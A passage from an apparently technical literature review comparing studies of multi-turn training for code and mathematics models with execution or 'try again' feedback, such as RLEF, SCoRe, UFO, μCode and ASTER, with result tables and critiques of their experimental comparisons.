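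Jin and colleagues also report that ReVeal solves problems that neither the original model nor the model trained with single-turn RL can solve in 128 attempts. However, their pass@128 counts a ReVeal trajectory of up to ten turns as one attempt, so ReVeal could write up to ten times as many programs as the other models. The result does not show that ReVeal would do better if every model could write the same number of programs.

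*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) removes the interpreter as well. The model writes a program, predicts its output for a given input, and uses that prediction to decide whether to submit or revise the program. Because its predictions may be poor at first, the model receives the real output early in training so that it does not learn to ignore the feedback.

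## Experiments that keep the turns and weaken the feedback

Besides an error message, a second turn gives a model another attempt and usually indicates that its last answer was wrong. The extra attempt and the indication of failure could alone produce gains like those of RLEF, even if the model ignored the test results. Researchers can check this by keeping the turns but deleting the feedback, replacing it with feedback on another problem, or cutting it to "wrong, try again". If the gain survives, the execution results did not cause it, but if it shrinks and nothing else changed, they probably contributed.

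### Deleting runtime messages from training dialogues

In the code-translation study, Chen and colleagues removed the messages about running the code from their dialogues and fine-tuned CodeLlama 13B again. These messages had appeared in 65.0 per cent of the Fortran-to-C++ dialogues and 44.2 per cent of the C++-to-CUDA dialogues. The table shows how many translations passed the unit tests.

| Training data | Fortran to C++, 652 programs | C++ to CUDA, 528 programs |
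|---|---|---|
| Code pairs | 449 (68.90%) | 351 (66.50%) |
| Full dialogues | 483 (74.10%) | 339 (64.20%) |
| Dialogues without execution feedback | 482 (73.93%) | 347 (65.72%) |

Deleting the feedback lowered the score by one program on the Fortran test and raised it by eight on the CUDA test, a difference that chance could easily produce. The lead over code pairs on the Fortran test shrank only from 34 programs to 33, so the text of the runtime messages wasn't the source of that lead.

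Execution still influenced the data in other ways. The "Questioner" model had read the runtime output before asking for each repair, so its remaining messages could still describe the fault. The final programs had also passed their tests. Compiler errors remained in 33.2 per cent of the Fortran dialogues and 6.1 per cent of the CUDA ones. Because each model wrote only one translation per program, the experiment also couldn't show whether training on runtime messages helps a model use them.

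### Scrambled and withheld feedback in RLEF

In one experiment on the use of feedback, Gehring and colleagues took models already trained with RLEF and replaced their feedback with feedback from an unrelated problem. They produced it by running an incorrect program for the unrelated problem on that problem's tests. The interaction still ended once the model's program passed the public tests for the original problem, so a request for another program meant that the last one had failed.

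With unrelated feedback, pass@1 fell, and it fell further as the researchers allowed more turns. Pass@10, which like pass@1 counts a whole trajectory as one attempt, fell only slightly. A model that can find its bug from an error message will solve the problem in most trajectories, while one that just tries something different each time will solve it in fewer, but often at least once in ten. The trained models seem to make targeted repairs when the message is accurate and otherwise try a variety of plausible programs, so part of what they learned does not depend on the content of the feedback.

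Unrelated feedback may also be worse than no feedback, because a message about inputs the program never received can mislead the model. The drop in pass@1 may therefore overstate how much real messages help.

In another experiment, the researchers withheld the test results during training. The 8B model always wrote three programs per problem and received only a request to try again between them. The scores are percentages of CodeContests problems solved with up to three programs.

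| Training of the 8B model | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 10.5 |
| One turn | 10.2 | 10.9 |
| Three turns, no test feedback | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| Three turns with test feedback (RLEF) | 17.2 | 16.0 |

Across the two sets combined, training without test feedback produced only about a quarter of RLEF's gain over the untrained model. On the test set alone, it did no better than single-turn training. This is good evidence that extra attempts alone don't explain RLEF's gain.

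However, the experiment removed more than the error messages. The interaction now continued even after a program had passed the public tests, so the model couldn't tell whether its last program had failed. It could also replace a correct program with a faulty one and lose the reward, since only the last program counted. The drop of about five points therefore reflects the loss of both the error messages and the signal that an answer was wrong. Gehring and colleagues could have separated the two by training a model with only "wrong, try again" as feedback and still stopping once a program passed the public tests, but they didn't. The drop also amounts to only about six validation problems and eight test problems.

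In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner version of this experiment with a software agent. They trained Qwen3.5 4B with RL to make a second attempt at an issue whenever its first patch failed the tests. The second attempt started from a clean copy of the repository, and the agent could read the failed patch and the test output. A variant kept the second attempt but removed the patch and the output from the prompt. The agent recovered from failures better when it was trained with the patch and the output, so the extra attempt alone didn't account for the benefit.

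They also compared retrying with this evidence to starting over, with two attempts per issue. Starting over worked better for the original model and for a model trained with ordinary GRPO. Only the model trained to recover from failures did better with the evidence. Similarly, the untrained models in RLEF gained little or nothing from feedback at an equal budget.

### Why the translation result differs

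The translation and RLEF results conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and colleagues measured first answers, while Gehring and colleagues measured success over three turns. RLEF's effect on first answers was small and uneven, so both studies are consistent with error messages doing little to improve first answers. The translation study's repair rounds don't show whether execution feedback in training helped later answers, because Chen and colleagues reported no repair results for the model trained without it.

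The effect of weakening the feedback also depends on the training algorithm. In SFT, the training data already contains the corrected program, so the model can still learn to write it if researchers delete the feedback message that led to it. In RL, the model has to find the correction itself, which is harder without the message. Execution feedback can therefore be important for producing good training data even if including its text in that data adds little.

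### How much detail helps

Zheng and colleagues varied the detail of the feedback at test time, using Llama 3.1 models with no special training on such feedback. The simplest feedback was only that the program had failed. Other versions listed the failed tests, or both the failed and passed tests. The most detailed, LDB, split the program into blocks, printed the values of variables as it ran, and prompted the model to find the faulty block. The table gives the percentage of CodeContests test problems solved when the model could write 3 programs and submit 1 (1@3), or write 300 and submit 100 (100@300).

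| Feedback | 70B: 1@3 | 70B: 100@300 | 8B: 1@3 | 8B: 100@300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent attempts) | 27.3 | 53.5 | 11.9 | 28.0 |
| Pass or fail | 28.8 | 55.9 | 10.9 | 30.9 |
| Failed tests | 29.5 | 56.2 | 10.9 | 29.5 |
| Failed and passed tests | 29.5 | 55.0 | 10.7 | 30.4 |
| LDB | 26.5 | 54.8 | 9.9 | 29.1 |

When the 70B model could write three programs, telling it only that it had failed raised its score 1.5 points over independent attempts. Listing the failed tests added another 0.7 points, or about one problem. With LDB's detailed traces, it scored slightly lower than with independent attempts. Every kind of feedback lowered the 8B model's score at this budget but raised it when the model could write 300 programs.

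Zheng and colleagues attribute this to how diverse the programs are. They gave variables standard names, so that renaming them would not count as a change, and measured how similar each program was to the one before it. More detailed feedback led to more similar programs. Small edits help when the program has a simple bug, but not when the approach is wrong, which they think is the usual problem in programming competitions.

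The explanation is plausible, but the differences are small. With 300 programs, the 70B model's scores with the best and worst feedback differ by 1.4 points, or about two problems. The results are stronger evidence that extra detail helped these models little than that it harmed them. Changing the instructions also made little difference. When the researchers told the 70B model to fix the failing test instead of just trying again, its 1@3 score at a higher temperature rose from 24.1 to 25.2, while its 100@300 score fell from 56.2 to 55.7.

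More precise feedback can help if it includes part of the diagnosis. *FLARE* (2026) adds a prediction of which line is faulty to the execution feedback. With GPT-4o mini, this raised the success rate from 50.3 to 54.9 per cent on LiveCodeBench and from 53.8 to 58.5 per cent on BigCodeBench. With a search budget of ten instead of one, the gains were larger, at 6.9 and 10.2 points. The model has to find the fault itself when given an LDB trace, but here it gets a predicted location. Using the predicted line without execution feedback did worse than using both, so the execution feedback still helped.

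Training may also change how much detail a model can use. Gehring and colleagues ran their RLEF models' programs on 20 tests, including private ones, and showed the models up to eight failures. The 70B model's score rose from 37.5 to 40.4 per cent on the validation set and rose to 41.2 per cent on the test set. The 8B model gained 0.9 points on the validation set but lost 1.6 on the test set. The extra feedback revealed some of the tests used for scoring, so the 70B model's gains may not reflect better debugging.

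### Fine-tuning on multi-turn reasoning

Zheng and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 70B on its own multi-turn trajectories. The model attempted each CodeContests training problem 200 times, with up to three turns per attempt. If its first program failed, it received the failed tests and an instruction to reason before writing the next one. The researchers kept the trajectories whose last program passed all tests. They deleted the instructions to reason, so that the model would learn to reason this way without being told to, and trained it to produce only the last response.

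Problems solved on the first attempt were separated from those solved after a failure, so single-turn and multi-turn data from the same model can be compared. At test time, all the models below ran at a temperature of 1.0 and could use up to three turns with feedback.

| Training data | 1@3 | 100@300 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 56.2 |
| Solutions supplied with CodeContests | 16.6 | 44.9 |
| First-attempt successes, code only | 26.8 | 58.3 |
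| Multi-turn successes, code only | 29.1 | 60.0 |
| Multi-turn successes with reasoning | 29.7 | 61.1 |

Training on the multi-turn examples scored 2.3 points (about four problems) higher than training on the single-turn ones with three programs. Including the reasoning added 0.6 points. The source of the answers had a larger effect, as using the solutions supplied with the dataset lowered the score by 7.5 points, perhaps because they differed so much from what the model would normally write. The multi-turn set also contained twice as many tokens as the single-turn set (285 million against 143 million), though much of this was context. Its problems were probably harder too, since the model had failed them at least once.

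Training also improved the best model's score without feedback, from 24.1 to 26.2 per cent with three independent attempts. With three turns, the trained model reached 29.7 per cent, so more than half of the gain appeared only when it could revise. Its successive programs also became less alike after training, which Zheng and colleagues credit for much of the improvement. They didn't give the trained model unrelated or simplified feedback, so the experiment can't show whether the model revised better because it understood the errors or because it tried more varied solutions.

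With only three programs (1@3), training may mostly have made the model less sensitive to a high temperature. The untrained model scored 29.5 per cent at a temperature of 0.2 with the same kind of feedback, almost as much as the trained model at 1.0. This could also help explain why Gehring and colleagues, who tested at 0.2, saw no improvement on the test set after fine-tuning the same model on its successful trajectories. The gain with 300 programs is harder to explain this way, because a large budget benefits from varied programs. With three programs, the trained model also did better on TACO at every level of difficulty, scoring 8.1 per cent on hard problems compared with 4.4 per cent for the untrained model.

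### "Wrong, try again" in mathematics

Math problems with known answers allow a simpler test, because there is no program to run and the only feedback is that the answer was wrong. If multi-turn training still helps, the benefit can't come from execution results.

In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B with PPO on 8,000 mathematics questions. The model was allowed a random number of attempts at each question, from one to five, and was told how many remained. A correct answer earned the same reward on any attempt. Across five benchmarks, the trained model solved an average of 45.6 per cent of problems with one attempt, 52.5 with two and 53.8 with four. A model trained with only one attempt per question solved 42.3 per cent with one attempt and 43.2 with two. The multi-attempt model therefore corrected about 13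 per cent of its first failures on the second attempt, while the single-attempt model corrected less than 2 per cent.

The evidence for better first answers is weak. In a separate single-attempt comparison, the multi-attempt model averaged 45.4 per cent across five benchmarks and the single-attempt model 43.5. The lead came from AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems), where the multi-attempt model solved six more problems in total. It solved ten fewer on MATH 500 and scored 3.6 points lower on OlympiadBench. Averaging the five percentages gives the two smallest sets far too much influence.

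Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a similar method, "unary feedback as observation" (UFO), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics problems with PPO, following each wrong answer with a short request to try again. They report up to 14 per cent higher multi-turn success than with single-turn RL, with no loss in first-answer accuracy.

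They also identified a reason why single-turn RL might make retries less useful. On problems that their single-turn model failed five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer all five times in about 70 per cent of cases. Liu, Wang and colleagues relate this, in a later version of the paper, to how concentrated the model's answers are. If $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$, the chance that two independent answers agree is

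$$\text{Coll}(q) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)^2$$

If RL raises the probability of one answer to 0.9, two attempts will agree at least 81 per cent of the time. When that answer is wrong, a model that is unaffected by "try again" will mostly repeat it. UFO discourages this with a penalty for repeated answers.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained the same Qwen2.5 3B model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using GRPO. They compared single-turn training with three multi-turn versions:

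1. Train on every answer in the trajectory, with a reward of 1 if the last answer is correct.
2. Use the same reward, but train only on the last answer.
3. Train on every answer, but reduce the reward when the correct answer comes later, to $1/\log_2(t+1)$ at turn $t$.

A correct answer on the second turn therefore earns 0.63 in version 3. With up to eight turns at test time, none of the multi-turn versions clearly beat single-turn training. On pass@8, which gives the model eight independent attempts, versions 1 and 2 did noticeably worse than single-turn training, while version 3 did almost as well.

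### Reconciling the mathematics results

Differences in how the two groups of researchers measured success explain more of their disagreement over UFO than model size does, since both used the same 3B model. The headline gain of 14 per cent comes from comparing five successive attempts by the multi-turn model with five independent attempts by the single-turn model. Liu, Song and colleagues object that successive attempts have a built-in advantage, because the model can use its earlier failures to rule out wrong answers.

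The advantage can be large. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.3, one wrong answer with probability 0.6, and another with probability 0.1. Two independent attempts include the correct answer with probability $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$. If the model instead avoids its first wrong answer and chooses between the other two in the same proportions as before, the probability is

$$0.3 + 0.6 \times \frac{0.3}{0.4} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.3}{0.9} \approx 0.78$$

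MMLU is an extreme case of how scores can rise without any improvement in reasoning, because each question has four options and UFO's test allowed five attempts. A model that never repeated an answer would score 100 per cent without knowing anything. UFO's score of 85.2 per cent on MMLU, against 66.8 per cent for single-turn RL, may therefore mostly reflect fewer repeated answers.

A fairer comparison in the UFO study gave every model five successive attempts. With each model taken at its best point in training, those trained with five or ten turns beat the single-turn model by a little over 6 per cent in relative terms, much less than 14 per cent. They also did better when they had only one attempt. Transfer to other datasets was mixed. After training on HotPotQA, a set of multi-step factual questions, UFO beat single-turn RL by 5.9 points on that dataset and by 5.1 on MMLU, but scored 2.6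 points lower on TheoremQA, a test of university-level mathematics.

The pass@8 results of Liu, Song and colleagues have a different problem, because they tested at temperature 0. At this setting a model always picks its most probable next token, so eight attempts at the same prompt should be identical apart from small numerical differences. Pass@8 therefore effectively measures first-answer accuracy. The eight-turn score can still be higher, because each new turn changes the prompt.

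On this reading, the results look more like UFO's. The single-turn model's pass@8 and eight-turn scores were about the same, so seven more chances hardly helped it. That fits the repeated answers that Liu, Wang and colleagues found after single-turn RL. The models from versions 1 and 2 gave worse first answers but caught up over eight turns, so they had learned to correct some of their mistakes but not to solve more problems in total.

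| Study | Training problems | Reward for a later correct answer | First answers against single-turn RL | Success with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Mixed mathematics | Full | Mixed | Higher |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues (UFO) | Competition-style mathematics | Halved with each turn | Slightly better | Higher |
| Liu, Song and colleagues, versions 1 and 2 | GSM8K | Full | Worse | About the same |
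| Liu, Song and colleagues, version 3 | GSM8K | Reduced with each turn | About the same | About the same |

Reducing the reward for later answers seems to protect the accuracy of first answers, because a correct first answer then earns more than a later one. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that halving the reward with each turn did not change the overall success rate but cut the number of attempts by about 10 per cent. Chung and colleagues gave full reward for later answers without a clear loss in first-answer accuracy, perhaps because a fifth of their questions allowed only one attempt and the model had this information for each question.

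GSM8K also leaves little room for improvement. Qwen2.5 3B solves most of the problems on the first attempt, so even correcting a much larger share of its mistakes would add few points to its score. Chung and colleagues' model failed over half of its problems on the first attempt, so it had much more to gain from retries. One easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence that multi-turn training doesn't help in mathematics generally. All three studies used small models from 2024, so their results may not carry over to stronger ones.

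Liu, Song and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect little from this kind of training. They call a task "complete information" if the earlier work adds almost nothing once the model knows its last answer and whether it was right:

$$H(X \mid R_n, F_1) \approx H(X \mid U_1, R_1, \ldots, U_n, R_n, F_1)$$

$H$ measures uncertainty about the correct answer $X$. $R_n$ is the last answer, $F_1$ is the feedback on it, and the other terms are earlier messages and outputs. The paper argues that in mathematics the model can redo the calculation, so it doesn't need to practise on failed attempts.

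This argument is less convincing for code. The problem statements in CodeContests contain the public tests, so a model could in principle work out how its program would behave on them, but in practice it often can't. An error message shows that the program returned 13 instead of 12, or ran out of time. This can help the model locate the mistake, whereas "wrong, try again" only rules out one answer. That would explain why RLEF lost most of its gain without test feedback, but confirming this would require a run on the same programming problems with only "wrong, try again" as feedback.

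## Experiments that keep the interaction data and change the algorithm

The training algorithm also affects what a model learns from a mistake and its correction. Given a task $x$ and a first answer $y_1$, SFT and RL both adjust the probability $\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)$ of a second answer $y_2$. In SFT, $y_1$ comes from another model or an older version of the same model, while in RL it comes from the model being trained.

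Training changes which mistakes a model makes. For example, a model may learn to handle empty lists and begin to fail on lists that contain text, while its SFT data still contains only repairs for empty lists. The comparison of DPO, KTO and NCA on UltraInteract used the same data for all three, but other models had made the mistakes in it. An experiment that trains a model on its own mistakes has to let the data change along with the algorithm.

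### SCoRe and the failure of imitated corrections

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem with two Gemini models. Their method, SCoRe, gives the model no execution feedback. Whether its first answer is right or wrong, the model receives the same instruction that there might be an error and that it should correct any it finds. Reference answers and tests determine the reward during training, but the model never sees the results.

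The researchers first tried SFT of Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own attempts at MATH problems. STaR keeps the records in which the model corrected a wrong answer, while Pair-SFT joins a wrong answer to a separately generated correct one. An extended version of each dataset adds records in which both answers are correct. All figures are percentages of 500 test problems.

| Training | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
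|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, extended | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, extended | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Given a hint that its answer might be wrong, the untrained model changed many correct answers to incorrect ones. Where SFT helped, it mostly taught the model not to change its answers.

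Kumar and colleagues found two causes. One was a mismatch between the mistakes in the training data and those the trained model makes. To test for it, they had the Pair-SFT model correct two sets of first answers, one from the original model and one it had just written itself. As training went on, it corrected more of the original model's mistakes and fewer of its own. The mismatch appeared even though the training data came from an earlier version of the same model.

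The other cause is that the model stops revising, which fresh data doesn't prevent. Ordinary multi-turn RL improved both the first and second answers but did not widen the gap between them. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it, so it doesn't have to learn to correct mistakes.

SCoRe counters this in two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and holds the first answer close to that of the original model:

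$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[R(x, y_2) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's first answers have moved from those of the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Because the model can't improve its first answers much, it has to increase its reward by correcting them. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of $\alpha\,(R(x,y_2) - R(x,y_1))$ to the second. With $\alpha = 2$, a wrong answer followed by a right one receives a total reward of 3, two right answers receive 2, and a right answer followed by a wrong one receives −1. First-answer accuracy was 60.0 per cent with or without the bonus, which suggests that the bonus didn't encourage deliberate first mistakes.

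Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points, moving the change in accuracy between the first and second answers from −11.2 points to +4.4. Changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones accounts for 14.4 points of the improvement, and correcting more wrong answers accounts for only 1.2. Single-turn RL is a more demanding baseline, since its first answers were correct 61.8 per cent of the time. SCoRe's second answers were 2.6 points more accurate than that, a difference of 13 problems, but required an extra output. With 32 outputs per problem, a majority vote over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while revising each of 16 answers once raised it by 10.5.

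The mismatch is clearer in the code results. The researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, then tested it on repairing faulty programs written by PaLM 2 and on revising its own programs for HumanEval.

| Training | Repairs of PaLM 2's programs (%) | HumanEval, first answer (%) | HumanEval, second answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Pair-SFT | 59.8 | 56.1 | 54.3 |
| SCoRe | 60.6 | 52.4 | 64.6 |

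Pair-SFT was almost as good as SCoRe at repairing another model's programs, but a model trained with it made its own programs worse when revising them. The two tests use different problems, which may explain part of the difference. SCoRe's gain in revising its own programs came mainly from fixing more of them, as the share it fixed rose from 7.9 to 15.2 per cent.

An ablation on MATH by Kumar and colleagues estimates the effect of the algorithm. Replacing RL with STaR in the second stage lowered second-answer accuracy from 64.4 to 58.4 per cent. Without the first stage, accuracy was 61.4 per cent with RL and 54.0 per cent with extended STaR. RL's advantage was thus about six or seven points with or without the first stage. As in RLEF's comparison of SFT and RL, this gap also reflects a difference in data.

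### μCode and one-step recoverability

If outdated mistakes are the problem, one can keep SFT and train on the current model's mistakes instead. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, does this by letting the student act and asking an expert what to do in the situations the student reaches. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programming with execution feedback in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*. They argue that their method, μCode, can replace multi-turn RL because a correct program can always be written in a single turn, whatever the earlier attempts were.

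To make this precise, let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that an ideal programmer would earn after history $s$. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total if the next program is $a$ and the ideal programmer takes over afterwards. The difference is the advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. It can never be positive, and its size is the cost of a bad program. A task is one-step recoverable if

$$-1 \le A^*(s,a) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

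Chen and colleagues use this version in *COBALT*. Jain and colleagues' definition requires only $A^* \le 1$, which is true of every task, but their proof also relies on the lower limit. They think programming meets the condition because tests check a program only against the problem, so earlier failures don't change which programs are correct.

From this they derive a limit on how much worse the trained model $\pi$ can be than the expert $\pi^*$:

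$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le O\big(T(\epsilon + \gamma(N))\big)$$

$J$ is the expected total reward, $T$ is the number of turns, and $\epsilon$ is how far the best model of this kind falls short of the expert. The term $\gamma(N)$ is the average regret after $N$ rounds of training, which shrinks as $N$ grows. At least one model from those rounds meets the limit. In tasks without recovery, the worst-case loss grows with $\epsilon T^2$, so recovery matters much more in long tasks. Leaving out constants, an $\epsilon$ of 0.02 over three turns gives a loss of 0.06 with recovery and 0.18 without it. Over fifty turns, the loss is 1 with recovery and 50 without it.

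We can learn little from the theorem about the value of feedback, because the ideal programmer would solve the problem on the first turn without any. A real model may fail for ten turns in a row, and the analysis puts all of that difficulty into $\epsilon$. The numerical condition is also weak. If the total reward for an interaction is at most 1, no mistake can reduce it by more than 1, even a mistake that nobody can undo, so we have to judge from the task itself whether recovery is possible.

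COBALT works best when the model can already recover from mistakes some of the time. Chen and colleagues grouped test problems by how often the model that collected their trajectories found a correct program. COBALT raised accuracy from 2.1 to 7.9 per cent on problems where that model succeeded in under a quarter of trajectories, and from 30.1 to 57.4 per cent where it succeeded in a quarter to a half. They add that one step may not be enough to recover when the model has misunderstood the problem or received misleading feedback. One step may also not be enough for software agents. In a programming competition, the model can start again with each new program, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a file or sends a wrong payment may have no single next action that fixes the mistake.

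μCode repeats the following steps:

1. The model attempts each problem over up to three turns and reads the errors from a public test.
2. A second model, the verifier, learns to score programs from all those collected so far, which the researchers have labelled correct or incorrect.
3. For each problem, the program with the highest score becomes the expert's answer.
4. SFT trains the original model to write that program after every history collected for the problem.

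The histories contain the model's own recent mistakes, as in RL, but every history for a problem is paired with the same target program. For example, the target is the same whether the error message is about an empty list or a missing import. The model can therefore learn to produce the target without using the error message. The separate repair model in the RLEF study had the same weakness.

Jain and colleagues trained Llama models on the 374 training problems of MBPP and compared μCode with Multi-STaR, which is SFT on the original model's successful multi-turn trajectories. For every score, the model has up to three turns. In the lower half of the table, the model writes five programs per turn, and the public test and a verifier are used to choose among them.

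| Method | 1B: MBPP | 1B: HumanEval | 8B: MBPP | 8B: HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One program per turn** | | | | |
| Untrained | 38.9 | 29.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 |
| Multi-STaR | 36.7 | 33.5 | 57.7 | 59.8 |
| μCode | 37.9 | 35.4 | 62.3 | 57.9 |
| **Five programs per turn** | | | | |
| Untrained | 48.5 | 34.3 | 68.1 | 61.2 |
| Multi-STaR | 47.9 | 39.6 | 68.6 | 63.2 |
| μCode | 50.7 | 41.7 | 68.8 | 62.2 |

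With one program per turn, μCode beat Multi-STaR on three of the four tests but beat the untrained model on only two. The clearest gain over Multi-STaR was 4.6 points, or 23 problems, for the 8B model on MBPP, and it disappears when the model can write five programs per turn. For the 1B model, accuracy rose more from turn to turn with μCode than with the baselines, so the training seems to have helped the model revise its programs somewhat better.

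Since μCode and Multi-STaR both use SFT, these differences come from the histories and the choice of targets. The experiments include no model trained with multi-turn RL, so they don't test whether imitation can replace it.

### Expert answers to the student's mistakes

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, compared three kinds of trajectories for training software agents, using the same SFT procedure for each. An expert model produced the first kind from start to finish, and the student model produced the second. In the third, the student began and the expert took over at a random point within the first 30 turns, so the expert could repair the student's mistakes. They kept only trajectories that passed the tests, and in the mixed ones they trained only on the expert's part.

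In relative terms, a 7B student trained on mixed trajectories resolved 14 per cent more issues than one trained on expert trajectories, and a 32B student resolved 13 per cent more. Training on the student's own successes could make it considerably worse, partly because some successful trajectories contained long loops of nearly identical actions. SFT teaches the student to copy everything in a successful trajectory, including unhelpful actions. On-policy data is therefore not enough for SFT, and the student also needs to be shown a better continuation from the point it has reached.

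*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) uses DAgger in a similar form. Each trajectory mixes turns from the student and the teacher, and the teacher supplies the answers for training. The resulting 4B agent outperformed several published 8B agents, though the agents also differed in many other ways.

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) keeps the expert's trajectories and changes the loss. At each step, the student proposes a next action. If that action is plausible but wrong, it becomes the rejected answer in a DPO pair, and the expert's action becomes the chosen one. Each step still follows the expert's history, so the student learns to avoid its own errors but gets no practice at recovering from them. The change of algorithm also adds data, because the rejected actions were not in the original trajectories.

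### The same RL after different preparation

Other researchers fix the RL stage and vary the trajectories used for SFT beforehand, a step known as a cold start. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of trajectory for mathematics with a Python interpreter. A stitched trajectory is ordinary written reasoning in which an editor or a model has replaced some calculations with code and its output. A real trajectory records a model choosing to run code, reading the result and continuing. Only real trajectories show how a model decides to use the tool and what it does after an unexpected result.

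The table gives average accuracy over 32 attempts on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

| Preparation | Qwen2.5 7B: 2024 | Qwen2.5 7B: 2025 | Qwen3 4B: 2024 | Qwen3 4B: 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with interpreter | 4.8 | 5.6 | 17.9 | 16.3 |
| SFT on stitched trajectories | 6.8 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| SFT on real trajectories | 17.9 | 18.2 | 33.2 | 29.8 |

Training on real trajectories gave far better results than training on stitched ones, but the two sets differed in more than format. The stitched set came from an earlier project, ReTool. The real set had a different teacher, only a third of its 3,000 problems came from ReTool, and a scoring model had selected most of its trajectories. Even after SFT on real trajectories, Qwen3 4B scored well below the 63.3 and 47.4 per cent it had achieved before SFT without the interpreter.

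Yu and colleagues then varied the RL algorithm, starting from the model trained on real trajectories. With plain GRPO, Qwen3 4B scored 54.7 per cent on AIME 2024 and 40.9 on AIME 2025. With a version of GRPO that let the probabilities of good tokens rise further in each update and penalised overlong answers, it scored 70.9 and 68.1, about 16 and 27 points higher. The researchers did not run RL on the model trained on stitched data, so we can't tell whether RL would have closed the gap between the datasets.

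In *ASTER*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) ran RL on the reasoning model Qwen3 4B Thinking after a cold start on each dataset. Neither the stitched set nor Yu and colleagues' real set beat RL without a cold start. Most trajectories in both sets call the interpreter only once or twice, and models trained on them learned to reason at length and use code for little more than a final check. A third set, with 45,000 trajectories and more frequent calls, did best.

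That set was also much larger and had a different teacher, so the researchers divided it by the number of calls and repeated the same RL starting from each part. The 4,000 trajectories with at least nine calls gave the highest final accuracy on AIME 2025, followed by the full set, the 37,000 with at most five calls, and the 22,000 with at most one. The amount of data can't explain this order, since the smallest set came first. Problem difficulty might, because harder problems probably need more calls, and the researchers did not report matching the parts for difficulty.

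The two studies got different results with the same model and data. Yu and colleagues found that their real trajectories clearly improved later RL for Qwen3 4B Thinking, which otherwise stopped using the interpreter. In *ASTER*, the same trajectories gave no advantage over direct RL. One likely reason is that Yu and colleagues allowed about 16,000 tokens per answer, while *ASTER* used a 32,000-token context. With more tokens, a reasoning model can solve more problems without code, which makes direct RL a stronger baseline. The studies also used different training problems and rewards.

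In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), search agents reached about the same accuracy with and without a cold start, but RL without one sometimes collapsed into garbled tool calls, which never happened after a cold start. Including tool-use data in pretraining may also help. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares base models pretrained with and without such data. After the same cold start and RL, the model pretrained with it trained more stably and performed better.

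### When the algorithm produces the data

Suppose $Y(D, A)$ is a model's score with data $D$ and algorithm $A$. The interaction between them is the amount by which the effect of changing the data depends on the algorithm:

$$I = \big[Y(D_2, A_2) - Y(D_1, A_2)\big] - \big[Y(D_2, A_1) - Y(D_1, A_1)\big]$$

If $I$ is zero, researchers can divide a gain into a part due to the data and a part due to the algorithm. *ASTER* suggests that $I$ can be very large. Qwen3 4B Thinking scored 72.7 per cent on AIME 2025 without tools. After SFT on the 4,000 tool-heavy trajectories it scored 54.6 with tools, and after RL it reached 85.0. Anyone who judged the trajectories by the score after SFT would have rejected them, although they were the best preparation for RL. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) cites earlier work that also found that high accuracy after SFT need not lead to high accuracy after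 RL.

The formula has a deeper problem when a model is trained by RL on its own attempts, because the researcher can no longer hold $D$ fixed. The model, the reward and the settings all determine which trajectories appear in training. One such setting is the maximum number of interpreter calls, which is part of the training procedure but acts by changing the data. Zhang and colleagues trained one model with a limit of 10 calls during RL and another with a limit of 50. When tests allowed 256 calls, the model trained with the higher limit scored 83.0 per cent and the other scored 77.7. When tests allowed only two calls, the model trained with the higher limit scored 32.3 per cent and the other scored 51.5.

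COBALT comes closer to holding the data fixed, because the model writes new continuations of the same recorded histories. On 572 held-out histories, the RL-trained model's programs had a hidden-test pass rate of 25.1 per cent, compared with 12.9 per cent for the programs in the original records. Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the successful records for comparison, so the figures don't show how well SFT would have worked with the same histories.

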